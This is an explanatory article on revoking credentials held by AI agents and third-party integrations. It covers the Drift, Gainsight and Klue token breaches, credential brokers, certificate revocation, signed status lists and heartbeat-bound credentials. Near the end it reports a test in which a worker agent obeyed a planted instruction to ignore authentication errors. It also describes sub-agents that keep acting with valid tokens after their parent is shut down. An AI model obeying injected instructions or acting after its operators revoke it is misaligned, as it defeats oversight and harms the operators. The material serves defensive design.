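A company can instead build the list by collecting each service's own record of the applications connected to it. For each grant, the list should give the account, the application's client ID, who approved the grant, what it permits, when it expires, how to revoke it and who can do so. API keys need separate entries, because a service's list of connected applications may not show them. The company should keep a copy that staff can read without the platform or the company's usual login.

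Jonathan Sander of Astrix Security said in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* that most companies have not built "even a basic inventory" of the credentials their programs use. Astrix sells products for managing such credentials, so he has an interest in making this claim. But Mandiant, Google's incident-response division, identified one Drift victim that may have been a former customer, which suggests that forgotten connections cause trouble and that companies should list the ones they no longer use.

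Even a complete inventory of Drift's access would have missed some of the credentials at risk, because Cloudflare's customers had pasted passwords and keys into support cases that the thief stole. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them, although it saw no suspicious use of them. It also had to warn customers to change any other secrets they had shared, since it could not cancel another company's keys.

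### Gainsight and Klue

Two later breaches followed the same pattern. Both involved a vendor that, like Drift, held tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, though neither depended on an AI agent.

In November 2025, Salesforce noticed requests made through Gainsight, a customer relationship management product, from network addresses that were not on the approved list. According to Gainsight's archived *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQS* (Krempges, 2025), Salesforce alerted the company on 19 November, when it knew of suspicious activity at only three customers. Salesforce then cut off all customers' Gainsight connections. ITPro's *Salesforce customers face second third-party incident this year with Gainsight breach* reports that Salesforce announced the revocation of Gainsight's access and refresh tokens on 20 November. Zendesk and HubSpot had shut off their own connections by 21 November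 and Gong by the next day, each on its own initiative.

The next case, in June 2026, involved Klue, which collects information about its customers' competitors. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), an intruder added token-collecting code to Klue's integration service. Salesforce noticed the activity the next day and alerted Klue, which replaced its OAuth credentials that morning. Datadog Security Labs dates the revocation for all customers to 13 June, while SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms Impacted by Klue Supply Chain Attack* dates it to 12 June.

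| Breach | First known misuse | First revocation | Action by other services, and later blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 8 August 2025 | 20 August, by Salesloft and Salesforce | Salesforce blocked the app on 27 or 28 August; Google revoked its tokens by 28 August |
| Gainsight | 8 November 2025, or late October | By 20 November, by Salesforce | Zendesk and HubSpot by 21 November; Gong by 22 November; Google by 26 November |
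| Klue | 11 June 2026 | 12 or 13 June, by Klue after Salesforce's alert | Salesforce blocked the app on 17 June; Gong had revoked its tokens by 19 June |

Salesforce took at least as long to stop the theft through Gainsight as the theft through Drift. Help Net Security's *Gainsight breach* dates the first unauthorised access to 8 November, 12 days before Salesforce announced the revocation. The gap for Drift was also 12 days. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* dates the start of the attack to late October, which would mean Salesforce was slower with Gainsight. Help Net Security also reports suspicious activity as late as 23 November, three days after the announcement. Logs can include failed attempts to use revoked tokens, so this does not prove that any token still worked.

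The other services acted much sooner after Salesforce's move, with Zendesk, HubSpot and Gong doing so within about two days. They may have learned from Drift to distrust a vendor's connections before anyone proved that thieves were using them.

Klue, the compromised platform, responded fastest, after a receiving service prompted it to act. It still controlled its systems and wanted to help. Five days later, Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) announced the company's own block on the application. Gong revoked Klue's access and tokens after Klue alerted it, according to Gong's *Klue Security Incident* (2026). If the intruder had locked out Klue's staff, Salesforce and Gong would have had to revoke access without Klue's help.

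### What a wide revocation breaks

Salesforce was cautious in cutting off every Gainsight customer when it knew of suspicious activity at three, and this interrupted a lot of legitimate work. Companies could no longer move data between the two products or log in to Gainsight through Salesforce. Some automated rules that used no Salesforce data also failed until Gainsight's engineers released a fix on 20 November. Other rules had shut off automatically after five failures in a row.

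As a precaution, Google disabled Gainsight's registrations with Google, so people who normally signed in to Gainsight with a Google account could not log in. Gainsight offered to help customers set up another login method. Krempges's *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs* (2025) lists revoking tokens, replacing all the client secrets and passing a security assessment among the conditions for restoring the registrations.

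Reconnection took weeks. Salesforce approved it on 10 December, HubSpot on 18 December and Gong on 19 December, and customers could reconnect Zendesk from 24 December. Each company reasonably wanted to check for itself that Gainsight was safe, so customers got their connections back one at a time.

Replacing the remaining credentials took longer still. In January 2026, Gainsight was asking some customers to replace keys for up to 19 kinds of connection, and it planned to disable any they had not replaced by 13 February. Disabling a key inside Gainsight stops Gainsight from using it, but a thief with a copy could still use it at the connected service until somebody cancelled it there.

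### Restricting where a token works

The export of Cloudflare's support cases took three minutes, so a fast revocation would not have protected them, but a limit installed beforehand might have. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* describes how thieves tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. This restriction blocked them without anyone having to detect the theft or send a command.

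An address restriction stops a thief who copies a token and uses it from another computer, but not an intruder who sends requests through the vendor's own servers, because those servers' addresses are approved. This risk is realistic, since Salesforce's alert to Klue concerned suspected activity from Klue's own integration service. Address restrictions are still worth having because they take little effort and blocked a real attack, but a company also needs a way to revoke the token.

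### A broker run by the customer

Drift kept many companies' tokens in one place, and many of those tokens worked from any computer. Under one proposal, the agent would hold only short-lived tickets and a credential broker run by the customer would keep the real credentials, leaving less to steal from a platform like Drift.

Suppose the manufacturer from the earlier example sets up a broker. Before placing an order, the purchasing agent proves its identity to the broker, which checks that the agent is still on the list of active agents and has permission to buy parts. The broker can then either give the agent an access token that the supplier's service will accept for five minutes, or keep the token and forward the order itself.

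An agent that holds a token from the broker can keep working for up to five minutes after the manufacturer removes it from the list. If the broker forwards the agent's requests instead of handing over a token, it can refuse the next one immediately, but all of the agent's traffic then has to pass through the broker, and a fault there interrupts work already under way.

In an emergency, the manufacturer can cut off the agent in one place, without help from the platform or from each service. The broker's records also supply most of the inventory. But a broker hosted in the platform's own cloud account would not count as an out-of-band path.

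It is uncertain how much a broker would have helped Drift's customers. Someone who copied a set of five-minute tickets and tried them the next day would have got nothing. But an intruder still inside the platform could have asked for fresh tickets, and one ticket would have lasted long enough for the export from Cloudflare, which took less than five minutes. The thief visited Cloudflare's account on five different days and would have needed new tickets each time, which would have left a record in Cloudflare's own systems. However, Cloudflare's Salesforce logs already showed the visits, and Cloudflare responded only after outsiders told it about the breach, so the broker's log would have helped only if somebody had read it or a program had raised an alarm.

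One objection to using a broker is that it also stores tokens. It holds credentials for all of a company's agents, so a break-in could be worse for that company than the loss of one vendor's tokens. The broker is also a single point of failure, because the agents stop if it does.

Supporters can answer the first part by noting that if 700 companies each run a broker, a thief has to break into 700 systems to get what Drift held in one. This answer fails if most companies rent their brokers from the same provider, which would then be as attractive a target as Drift was. A company can also make the real credentials usable only from the broker's address, so that a copied credential fails elsewhere, as Okta's did. Neither measure stops an intruder who takes control of the broker and sends requests from it.

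To prepare for outages, the company can run a second copy of the broker, but then it has another system to protect and another list to keep up to date. It can instead issue tickets that last longer. If tickets last an hour and agents renew them after 30 minutes, an agent has at least 30 minutes of authority left when the broker fails. But a revoked agent can then keep working for up to an hour. For payments, it is probably better to use short tickets and let the agent pause when the broker is down.

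A customer cannot put a broker in front of a product like Drift unless the vendor's software can request tickets. A company can start with the agents it builds itself. For products it buys, it can restrict network addresses and keep its inventory current until then. It should also keep a copy of that inventory outside the broker, because after a breach of the broker the company would have to revoke the real credentials at each service.

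## Web certificates, signed revocation lists and short lifetimes

Salesforce could cut off Drift on its own because it had issued the tokens it was checking. A gateway that accepts another company's credentials has to get revocation information from an outside source, which may be down when the gateway needs it. Web browsers have the same problem with websites' certificates, and browser makers have tried several solutions on hundreds of millions of browsers.

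A certificate is a signed file that ties a domain name to a public key, so a browser can confirm it has reached the real site. The certificate authority is the issuer, and the browser is the verifier. If someone steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but the thief's copy of the certificate does not change. According to APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), the authority's revocation list is the only record of the revocation. In theory, an authority could undo a revocation by deleting its entry from the list. APNIC says an authority must never do this, but an intruder who controlled the list could do it anyway.

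### Why browsers stopped asking the issuer

With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser checks one certificate with the authority while the page loads. The authority signs its reply, which lists the certificate as good, revoked or unknown, as *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) explains. A reply typically stays valid for a few days.

Browser makers chose to fail open when no reply came, a policy they call soft-fail. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by a Google Chrome engineer, gives the reasons. OCSP servers were sometimes unreachable, and hotel Wi-Fi often blocked them until guests logged in. If browsers had failed closed, anyone who disabled an authority's OCSP server could have taken down many websites.

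But failing open defeats the purpose of the check. An earlier post, ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen certificate, an attacker has to intercept traffic between a visitor and the real site, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi access point. The attacker can then block the OCSP request too, and the browser accepts the revoked certificate. An attacker who can't block the request may save a "good" reply from before the revocation and present it with the certificate until the reply expires.

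ImperialViolet makes an exception for signed programs and documents that arrive by email. Somebody who can send a victim a file usually can't also block the victim's OCSP requests, so the check has some value even if it fails open. A stolen agent token is more like the emailed file, because the thief can use it from anywhere and usually has no control over the link between the gateway and the issuer. A gateway that queries the issuer and fails open will therefore catch many thieves while the issuer is up, but none while it is down. A thief who is already inside the platform may be able to take the issuer down.

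Web certificate authorities are now phasing out OCSP. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, turned off its service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because each query revealed to the authority which site somebody was visiting. The service also took considerable resources to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its busiest in 2025. Google's certificate authority, Google Trust Services, planned to drop OCSP too, but postponed the removal until 1 May 2026 after some customers asked for more time (*OCSP Support Update*, 2025).

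### Stapled replies and pushed lists

One alternative was stapling, in which the website fetches the signed OCSP reply and presents it with its certificate. The browser doesn't have to contact the authority, but an attacker can leave the reply out. A marker called Must-Staple in the certificate tells the browser to require a reply. In *Ending OCSP*, Let's Encrypt reports that only a very small percentage of its customers requested the marker, and it set 7 May 2025 as the date it would start refusing all such requests.

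An agent could carry a recent signed proof of its status in the same way. The gateway would not need to connect to the publisher, and an agent that could not get a fresh proof would have to stop, much as it would when heartbeats ended.

Browser makers also began sending out lists of revoked certificates in advance. In 2012 Google decided to deliver a list to Chrome through the browser's update system. An attacker can defeat an OCSP check by blocking it only during the attack, but as ImperialViolet points out, defeating a pushed list requires blocking every update from the moment of revocation onwards.

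Chrome's revocation list held about 35,000 entries in 2025, roughly 1% of all revocations, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. The full set was too large to send to every browser uncompressed, since the certificate authorities' lists came to about 300 MB and browsers would have had to download them repeatedly. *CRLite*, a 2017 paper by Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, proposed compressing all the lists into one small file that the browser keeps and uses to check whether a certificate has been revoked.

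Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found early versions of CRLite too large as well. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) describes the more compact data structure that solved the problem, when the web had over 900 million valid certificates and over 8 million revoked ones. Mozilla switched CRLite on for all desktop users with Firefox 137, due on 1 April 2025 according to Feisty Duck's *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* (2025). Firefox updates its copy of the revocation data every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kB a day on average.

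Firefox can keep rejecting a certificate it has already recorded as revoked while the certificate authority is offline. But a new revocation must come from the authority and pass through Mozilla's servers, which can take hours. That delay is tolerable for websites but too long for an agent that places orders. A company has far fewer agents than the web has certificates, though, so it can send its gateways a complete revocation list every few minutes.

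Engineers have proposed similar lists for systems other than browsers. *Atlas* (2026) describes a design for connected devices in which gateways subscribe to a compressed list from each manufacturer and drop connections from compromised devices without contacting the authority. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes a mobile-network list that stores revoked serial numbers as ranges. If an issuer gave the purchasing agent and its sub-agents consecutive numbers, a single range could revoke them all.

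### Certificates that expire sooner

In 2014, certificate authorities typically issued certificates that lasted several years. ImperialViolet argued that if certificates lasted only days, "revocation would take care of itself". By August 2025 the maximum lifetime was 398 days. De Wet reported in *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP* that Let's Encrypt would begin issuing 45-day certificates the following May.

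Short lifetimes don't stop someone who can get a new certificate. An attacker who controls a website can pass a certificate authority's ownership check and get one, then go to another authority if the first revokes it. An agent with a working refresh token can likewise keep getting new tokens. Short lifetimes also increase the load on the issuer and leave less time to repair it if it fails, because every agent needs a new token before its old one expires.

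### Looking up one bit

Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, apply the idea of a signed list to access tokens and other signed credentials. Their specification reached draft 21 in June 2026 and is meant to become an internet standard. The list has one or more bits for each token, and with one bit, 0 means valid and 1 means revoked. A gateway uses it as follows:

1. Check the token's own signature and expiry time, and reject the token if either fails.
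2. Read two values that the issuer put in the token, the address of a list and the token's position on it.
3. Download the list or use a saved copy, then check the list's signature, address and expiry time.
4. Divide the position by eight. The whole number gives the byte, counting from zero, and the remainder gives the bit within it.

Suppose the token's position is 13. Dividing by eight gives 1 with a remainder of 5, so the gateway checks bit 5 of byte 1. In an example from Looker and colleagues, that byte is 10100011. They count bits from the right, starting at zero, so bit 5 is 1 and the gateway refuses the token.

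The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a similar format for signed digital documents such as employee IDs. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) requires at least 131,072 entries, which take up 16 kB and compress to a few hundred bytes if only a handful are revoked. It counts bits from the left. A gateway that read the byte above in this order would find a 0 and accept the revoked token, so developers should test each gateway with a token they know to be revoked.

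Both formats have two time limits. Nobody should rely on the list after its expiry time, which Longley and colleagues call validUntil. The "ttl", or time to live, sets how long the gateway keeps its copy before looking for a newer one. The Token Status List measures ttl in seconds and the W3C format in milliseconds, so a developer who copied a value of 900,000 from the W3C format into a Token Status List would turn 15 minutes into more than ten days.

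Anyone who relies on a list to stop an agent should set both its ttl and its expiry date with care. Looker and colleagues give a sample list with a ttl of 12 hours and an expiry date 7,000 days after signing. The sample only illustrates the format, but a gateway that received a real list with those values and then lost contact with the publisher could keep using it for 19 years.

The two formats handle an expired or unavailable list differently. Looker and colleagues say the gateway "SHOULD" reject the token, but in internet standards "SHOULD" allows exceptions for good reason. Longley and colleagues have the software report a retrieval error, and the gateway's owner decides whether to fail open or fail closed.

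### How long a revoked agent can keep working

Suppose the manufacturer's gateway uses a signed list that is valid for 15 minutes and downloads a new one only when its copy expires. The table shows the longest possible revocation window for a token issued just before someone decided to revoke it. The agent's renewals may have stopped because the issuer is down or because the issuer now refuses the agent's refresh token.

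| Situation | Gateway's rule | One-hour token | Five-minute token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher working, renewals stopped | Either | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Publisher down, renewals stopped | Fail closed | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Publisher down, renewals stopped | Fail open | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Publisher down, agent still renewing | Fail closed | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Publisher down, agent still renewing | Fail open | No limit | No limit |

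When the gateway fails closed, the window is the time left on the token or the list, whichever is shorter. When it fails open, the window is the time left on the token. The purchasing agent's token had 50 minutes left at 10:10, so its figure in the third row would be 50 minutes. Without any list, the gateway would accept a new token for its full lifetime, whether that is one hour or five minutes.

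The revocation list adds no protection for a five-minute token if renewals have stopped. If renewals continue, as in a lockout, short token lifetimes don't provide protection by themselves. Each new token gets its own position on the list, and the gateway's old copy shows that position as valid. Even a working publisher can't keep up with renewals by marking tokens as revoked one at a time, so somebody also has to block the refresh token or have the gateway refuse the agent by name.

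The publisher can make failing closed less disruptive by signing a new list every five minutes and keeping each one valid for 15 minutes. If the gateway fetches each list as it appears, a revocation takes about five minutes to arrive, and the gateway's copy is always valid for at least ten more minutes when an outage begins. Looker and colleagues recommend counting the ttl from download to spread the load on the publisher, but with a ttl of five minutes that can double the delay to about ten minutes.

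A gateway can also fail closed more easily than a browser, since it sits in a data centre and never has to get through a Wi-Fi login page. The list is signed, so the gateway can fetch it from any of several hosts without trusting them. But more hosts don't help if the signer is down, because there is no new list to copy.

### A second signer

People who run websites on a hosting platform often can't revoke their own certificates because, as *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) explains, the platform obtained the certificate and holds the private key. Certificate authorities can revoke a certificate for anyone who proves control of the domain, but platforms rarely build this into their procedures. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) argues that certificate owners should be able to revoke independently of the authority that issued the certificate. A manufacturer whose agents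 get their tokens from a platform could likewise argue that it should be able to revoke those tokens independently of the platform.

Both list formats allow someone other than the issuer to sign the list. Looker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the issuer tells this separate signer which tokens to revoke. If the signer takes instructions only from the platform, it can't revoke any more tokens while the platform is down, so for an out-of-band path it must also accept instructions from the manufacturer's staff. The issuer also decides which list each token points to, so an intruder with the issuer's key could create tokens that point to a different list or to none. The gateway should therefore refuse any token that doesn't point to the expected list.

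Some small projects for AI agents differ on who signs the revocation list. According to Ratify's *Revocation*, the person who delegated authority to the agent signs a list valid for one hour, and can host it themselves or have a separate service do so. In Clawdentity's *Revocation Model*, the registry signs the list, so a company can revoke an agent only while the registry is working.

*Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, July 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes revoking an authorisation with a single signed message that anyone can deliver. The message names the authorisation, the person or organisation revoking it, the time and optionally the reason. The gateway's owner installs the revoker's public key in advance, which Schrock calls pinning the key. The gateway can then check the message without a network connection and without trusting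 whoever delivered it.

Schrock specifies nine checks for a revocation statement. The statement must have the right version number and exactly the expected fields. It must match the authorisation that the gateway holds, including a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the approved action, so that nobody can reuse the statement against a different action. The revoker's name must correspond to a pinned key, and the key identifier must match that key. The statement must include a revocation time that is not in the future. The signature must be valid under the pinned key and cover the fields' current contents.

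Schrock calls this procedure fail-closed because a statement that fails any check has no effect. But the agent then keeps its authority, so for the manufacturer a faulty revocation fails open. If the clock on the duty manager's laptop is three minutes fast, the gateway will reject a genuine statement for three minutes. The manager should check that the gateway accepted the statement, and should practise with the software beforehand.

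To revoke the purchasing agent, the duty manager could sign a revocation statement with the hardware key from the safe and post it on two web hosts independent of the platform. The gateway would check both every minute. If both were unreachable, someone could take the statement to the gateway on a memory stick. The draft covers only receipts, commits and delegation records as targets, so the manufacturer would have to revoke the agent's delegation record or agree a new target type with the gateway's owner. The manufacturer would also need the record's identifier and hash, which belong in the inventory that staff can read during an outage.

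This design has had little testing. Schrock reports that verifiers in JavaScript, Python and Go agree on 19 test cases with real signatures, but one team maintains all three.

### Withheld statements, stolen keys and false alarms

An attacker who controls the gateway's network connection could let orders through while blocking the two hosts, and the gateway would detect nothing unusual. Schrock warns against treating the absence of a statement as proof that nobody has revoked the authorisation. A gateway that needs to rule out revocation must get separate, recent evidence of the agent's status.

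If the second authority signs the 15-minute list every few minutes, even when there is nothing to revoke, the gateway will notice when the lists stop. But a key used that often can't stay in a safe. The manufacturer could use two keys, with an online key for the routine lists and the hardware key for revocation statements. A thief who stole the online key could keep sending lists with no revocations on them, so the gateway should honour a statement signed with the hardware key whatever the list shows.

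The hardware key can sign only revocations, but recovering from its theft would still be awkward. Under Schrock's rules a valid revocation never expires, so the manufacturer would have to remove the stolen key from the gateway and issue new authorisations where needed. Removing the key also invalidates every genuine revocation signed with it. Unless the gateway has stored those decisions separately, the manager must sign them again with a new key before the old one is removed, or agents that the company revoked months ago could regain access.

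False revocations could also come from an employee with a grudge or an extortionist who has obtained a key. Schrock's rule makes this fairly easy, since one valid statement from any pinned revoker is enough to revoke an agent. Requiring several signers would make it harder. If the gateway holds three revokers' keys and requires two signatures, a thief needs two keys to halt purchasing, and the company can still revoke an agent after losing one key.

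Requiring a second signature, however, delays revocation. If the second signer needs 20 minutes to wake up and find a key, the agent has 20 more minutes to buy parts. An attacker can also prevent revocation by disabling two of the three signers, whereas under a one-signature rule they would have to disable all three. A company that can't reach its own login system at three in the morning may also be unable to reach two of its managers.

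The best rule probably depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. One signature could be enough to suspend a single agent for an hour, and two could be required to extend the suspension, make it permanent or stop every agent at the gateway. Both list formats already distinguish a reversible suspension from a revocation. Schrock's statements are always permanent, so the gateway's owner would have to add the temporary hold and the count of signatures.

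### Status on a public ledger

A public ledger, such as a blockchain, is another place to publish revocations. Many computers hold copies, so the record can survive the loss of the platform and of any one host. The history is also hard to alter, so an intruder couldn't quietly delete an entry, as APNIC notes a certificate authority could. Old revocations would remain visible, whereas most records of revoked certificates disappear soon after the certificates expire, according to *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency*.

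Somebody still has to publish the revocation when a ledger is used. *zk-X509* (2026) describes a system that lets people prove their identity on a blockchain with an ordinary certificate, but the system still checks the certificate authority's revocation list, which authorities typically update every 24 to 72 hours. If the authority were down, no new revocations would reach the ledger. The manufacturer would need its own signing key with permission to write to the ledger, and that key could be lost or stolen like any other.

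The gateway also needs a way to read the ledger. Many gateways would query a server that keeps a searchable copy, and that server could be out of date, unreachable or run dishonestly. *OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), a proposed registry for agents and their tools, includes such a server, called an indexer. It also has a central "Root platform" that authorises the other servers, and Xu lists coordination between several roots as unfinished work. For a manufacturer with one gateway, a signed list on two ordinary web hosts would do the same job with fewer parts to maintain. A ledger makes more sense when many companies need to see the same revocations and none of them trusts another to keep the list.

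## Heartbeat credentials that expire when renewal stops

A heartbeat credential expires soon after the system in charge of the agent stops sending heartbeats, so an operator can revoke the agent by switching off the sender. Unlike a signed revocation list, this method works without anyone publishing a revocation or the gateway receiving one.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) presents a detailed version for AI agents. It addresses what Deochake calls zombie agents, sub-agents that keep using valid credentials after someone shuts down the parent agent that started them. In one example, a coding assistant starts 50 sub-agents to repair a company's software, then goes wrong, and the operator stops it. The sub-agents hold one-hour tokens, so they keep releasing faulty code until the tokens expire. South had described revocation as "largely unsolved" for tokens that agents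 pass down a chain and services check offline.

### Leases

The idea behind heartbeats dates from the 1980s. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, defined a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over property (in their system, a file) for a limited time. A workstation with a ten-second lease on a file could use its own copy without asking the server. The server let nobody else change the file until the workstation agreed or the lease ran out, so if the workstation crashed, other users waited at most ten seconds.

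A longer lease needs fewer renewals but causes a longer wait after a crash. Gray and Cheriton calculated that ten-second leases on unshared files would give the server only 4.5% more traffic than leases that never expired. The first few seconds of a lease therefore provided most of the saving in traffic, so there was little reason to make leases longer.

AWS's software holds leases on its physical servers, and stock exchanges similarly cancel a trader's orders when the trader's connection drops. In most lease systems, the server that grants the lease also tracks it. Deochake's version puts the evidence of renewal in a signed message, so a gateway that has no contact with the sender can check it.

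### Signing, proving and checking

The parent has a private key that it uses only for heartbeats, and the gateway stores the matching public key in advance. When the parent creates a sub-agent, it gives the sub-agent a separate private key and a credential. The credential contains a hash of the parent's heartbeat public key and the sub-agent's name, which ties the sub-agent to that parent.

The protocol divides time into numbered intervals. With ten-second intervals, the number is the clock time in seconds divided by ten and rounded down. Once per interval, the parent creates a heartbeat:

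1. Work out the current interval number.
2. Hash that number together with the heartbeat public key.
3. Sign the hash, and send the number, hash, signature and public key to the sub-agents.

A sub-agent that wants to make a request builds a proof:

1. Get a random number, called a challenge, from the gateway.
2. Combine the challenge with the interval number and signature from a recent heartbeat.
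3. Sign the combination with its own key, and send the result with its credential and the heartbeat.

The gateway then checks the proof:

1. Subtract the heartbeat's interval number from the current one, and refuse the request if the difference is too large.
2. Recompute the heartbeat's hash and check the parent's signature with the stored key.
3. Recompute the hash of the parent's key and the sub-agent's name, and compare it with the one in the credential.
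4. Check the sub-agent's signature.

The challenge prevents anyone from recording a proof and using it again. A thief needs both the sub-agent's private key and a recent heartbeat.

The published procedure does not reject heartbeats with interval numbers in the future, although Deochake's tests do, so a developer would have to add that check. A parent can ask its sub-agents to shut down by sending a special heartbeat with the number 2⁶⁴ − 1. A gateway without the check could treat that heartbeat as permanently fresh, which would give a sub-agent that ignored the request access with no time limit.

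The procedure also checks only one parent. If somebody kills the agent at the top of a hierarchy, an agent in the middle could keep signing heartbeats for the agents below it. The gateway therefore has to check a heartbeat from every level, as implied by Deochake's estimate that the work grows with the depth of the hierarchy.

### Where the 41 seconds come from

Deochake proves that the revocation window W, measured from the moment the parent stops signing, has an upper limit:

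W ≤ Wmax + Δh + ε

Wmax is the maximum heartbeat age the gateway allows, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the gateway's. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, an interval of 10 seconds and a clock error of 1 second, the limit is 41 seconds.

Suppose the parent signs heartbeat 500 when its clock reads 5,000 seconds, and someone kills the parent immediately afterwards. The gateway accepts a heartbeat from the current interval or any of the three before it, so it accepts number 500 until interval 504 begins at 5,040 seconds. That is ten seconds longer than the maximum age of 30 seconds, because the gateway counts whole intervals and treats the heartbeat as new until interval 500 ends. If the gateway's clock is a second slow, it accepts the heartbeat for 41 seconds.

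If the parent stopped at 5,009 seconds, the window would be only 31 seconds, plus any clock error. The limit does not include the time somebody takes to notice the problem and switch off the parent. It also covers only new requests, so the manufacturer's queued payment would still go out at 18:00.

### What the experiments measured

Deochake ran the tests on one Apple M2 workstation. Some tests used simulated agents, and others used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to edit files, query databases and run commands in an isolated test environment. The table compares the measured windows with the limits.

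| Test | Measured | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| One-second interval | 4.68 s | 5 s |
| Two-second interval | 7.8 s | 8 s |
| Ten-second interval | 39.2 s | 40 s |
| Three-level hierarchy | 8.16 s | 8 s |
| Five GPT-4o-mini workers | 11.9 s | 20 s |
| 49 agents in four levels | 16.0 s | 20 s |

Deochake counts the three-level run as a pass, although the refusal came 0.16 seconds after the nominal limit. Clock error is an unlikely cause on a single machine. The delay may appear because the test recorded the first refused request, which comes slightly later than the last accepted one. Whatever the cause, a company that must stop an agent within a fixed time should leave some margin.

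In the test with five workers, Deochake killed the parent and counted the tool calls (requests to use a file, database or other tool) that the workers made afterward. Workers with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds. Workers with heartbeat credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the total of 175 depends mainly on when Deochake stopped counting. At that rate, the workers with ordinary tokens could have made about 14,000 calls in a full hour.

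Forty-eight calls could still do a lot of damage if each one placed an order. At the same rate, a 41-second window would allow about 160 calls, unless the gateway also capped the number of operations.

The largest hierarchy had one agent at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the top agent, the gateway refused all 48 others within 16 seconds. The lowest level lost access within 15.4 seconds, so delays did not add up from one level to the next.

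In another test, a worker received a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. It obeyed, but the gateway refused all ten calls the worker made after its heartbeat expired. With only software guardrails, which filter an agent's instructions and output, the worker made 20 calls after revocation. The gateway should also stop more capable models, because its refusal does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

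Deochake's 90-fold improvement over OAuth comes from dividing a one-hour token lifetime by a 40-second window. Against a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold. A gateway that queries a working issuer on every request can stop an agent faster than a heartbeat or a five-minute token, so heartbeats are most useful when the issuer may be unreachable.

The protocol added 0.71% to the time the GPT-4o-mini agents spent on five tasks, a negligible amount. But Deochake simulated long-distance networks by adding delays between programs on the same workstation. Nobody has reported how the protocol behaves across real data centres during an outage. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) credits the protocol with establishing revocation throughout a hierarchy if its assumptions about timing and keys hold.

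### What works offline

The gateway can check a heartbeat without any network connection other than the one carrying the agent's request. In one test with two-second intervals, Deochake cut off a sub-agent after a single heartbeat. The check accepted that heartbeat for the current interval and the next three, then refused it at eight seconds. A gateway that had not stored the parent's key before losing its connection would refuse every request.

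The agent can't stay offline for long, because it needs a new heartbeat at least every 30 to 40 seconds. If the platform signs the heartbeats, its agents lose their authority within 41 seconds when the platform goes down or the network between the platform and the agents fails.

Heartbeat credentials don't help when operators are locked out of the platform, because it keeps signing renewals and nobody can stop it. An intruder who controls the platform can also keep the renewals going.

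To guard against intruders, Deochake proposes keeping the heartbeat key in a secure enclave, protected hardware that signs messages without revealing the key. Deochake argues that misusing the key would then require an attack on the hardware itself. That seems too optimistic, because an intruder who controls the parent's software may be able to request the next heartbeat from the enclave just as the legitimate software does. The enclave does help once the company has switched off the machine, because the intruder has no copy of the key to use elsewhere.

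The enclave has to protect the parent's main identity key as well as its heartbeat key. In Deochake's scheme, the parent derives its heartbeat key and its sub-agents' keys from the identity key. A thief who obtained the identity key could calculate all the others and sign heartbeats for every level below.

If somebody steals a heartbeat key, each gateway has to stop trusting it, and Deochake acknowledges that this needs a network update. A partly offline design then has the same problem as a revocation list. To deal with this, the manufacturer could let the duty manager cancel the stolen key with their hardware key, or have someone remove the stolen key by hand at each gateway.

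Revoking one sub-agent while its siblings keep working is also less secure than Deochake suggests. The parent is supposed to stop sending heartbeats to that sub-agent, but all of the parent's sub-agents receive the same heartbeat, and the gateway does not check who received it. The excluded sub-agent could get a copy from a sibling or intercept one on the network. Including the sub-agent's name in each heartbeat would fix this. Deochake's faster implementation signs a heartbeat in about 0.05 milliseconds, so signing separate heartbeats for 1,000 sub-agents would take about 50 milliseconds per interval.

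Deochake proposes adding heartbeats to OAuth by putting extra fields in access tokens, and letting the tokens last 24 hours because the heartbeat would limit their use. This is risky while some services still run older software, which normally ignores fields it does not recognise and so would accept a stolen token for the full 24 hours. A company should keep its tokens short-lived until it has sent each service a token with an old heartbeat and confirmed that the service refuses it.

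*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a controller that repeatedly grants short-term permissions instead of long-lived tokens. The controller records each renewal, and a sub-agent's permission can never outlast its parent's. Like heartbeats, these permissions lapse if the controller stops, but they also lapse at services that only check expiry times.

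### Slow clocks

A gateway that checks heartbeats depends on its clock instead of a connection to the issuer. If its clock runs slow, old heartbeats look newer than they are, and the gateway accepts an agent for longer after renewal stops. If its clock runs fast, the gateway refuses agents too early. Gray and Cheriton described the same asymmetry for leases. A workstation with a slow clock might use a lease that had already expired by the server's clock, while a fast clock only caused extra traffic.

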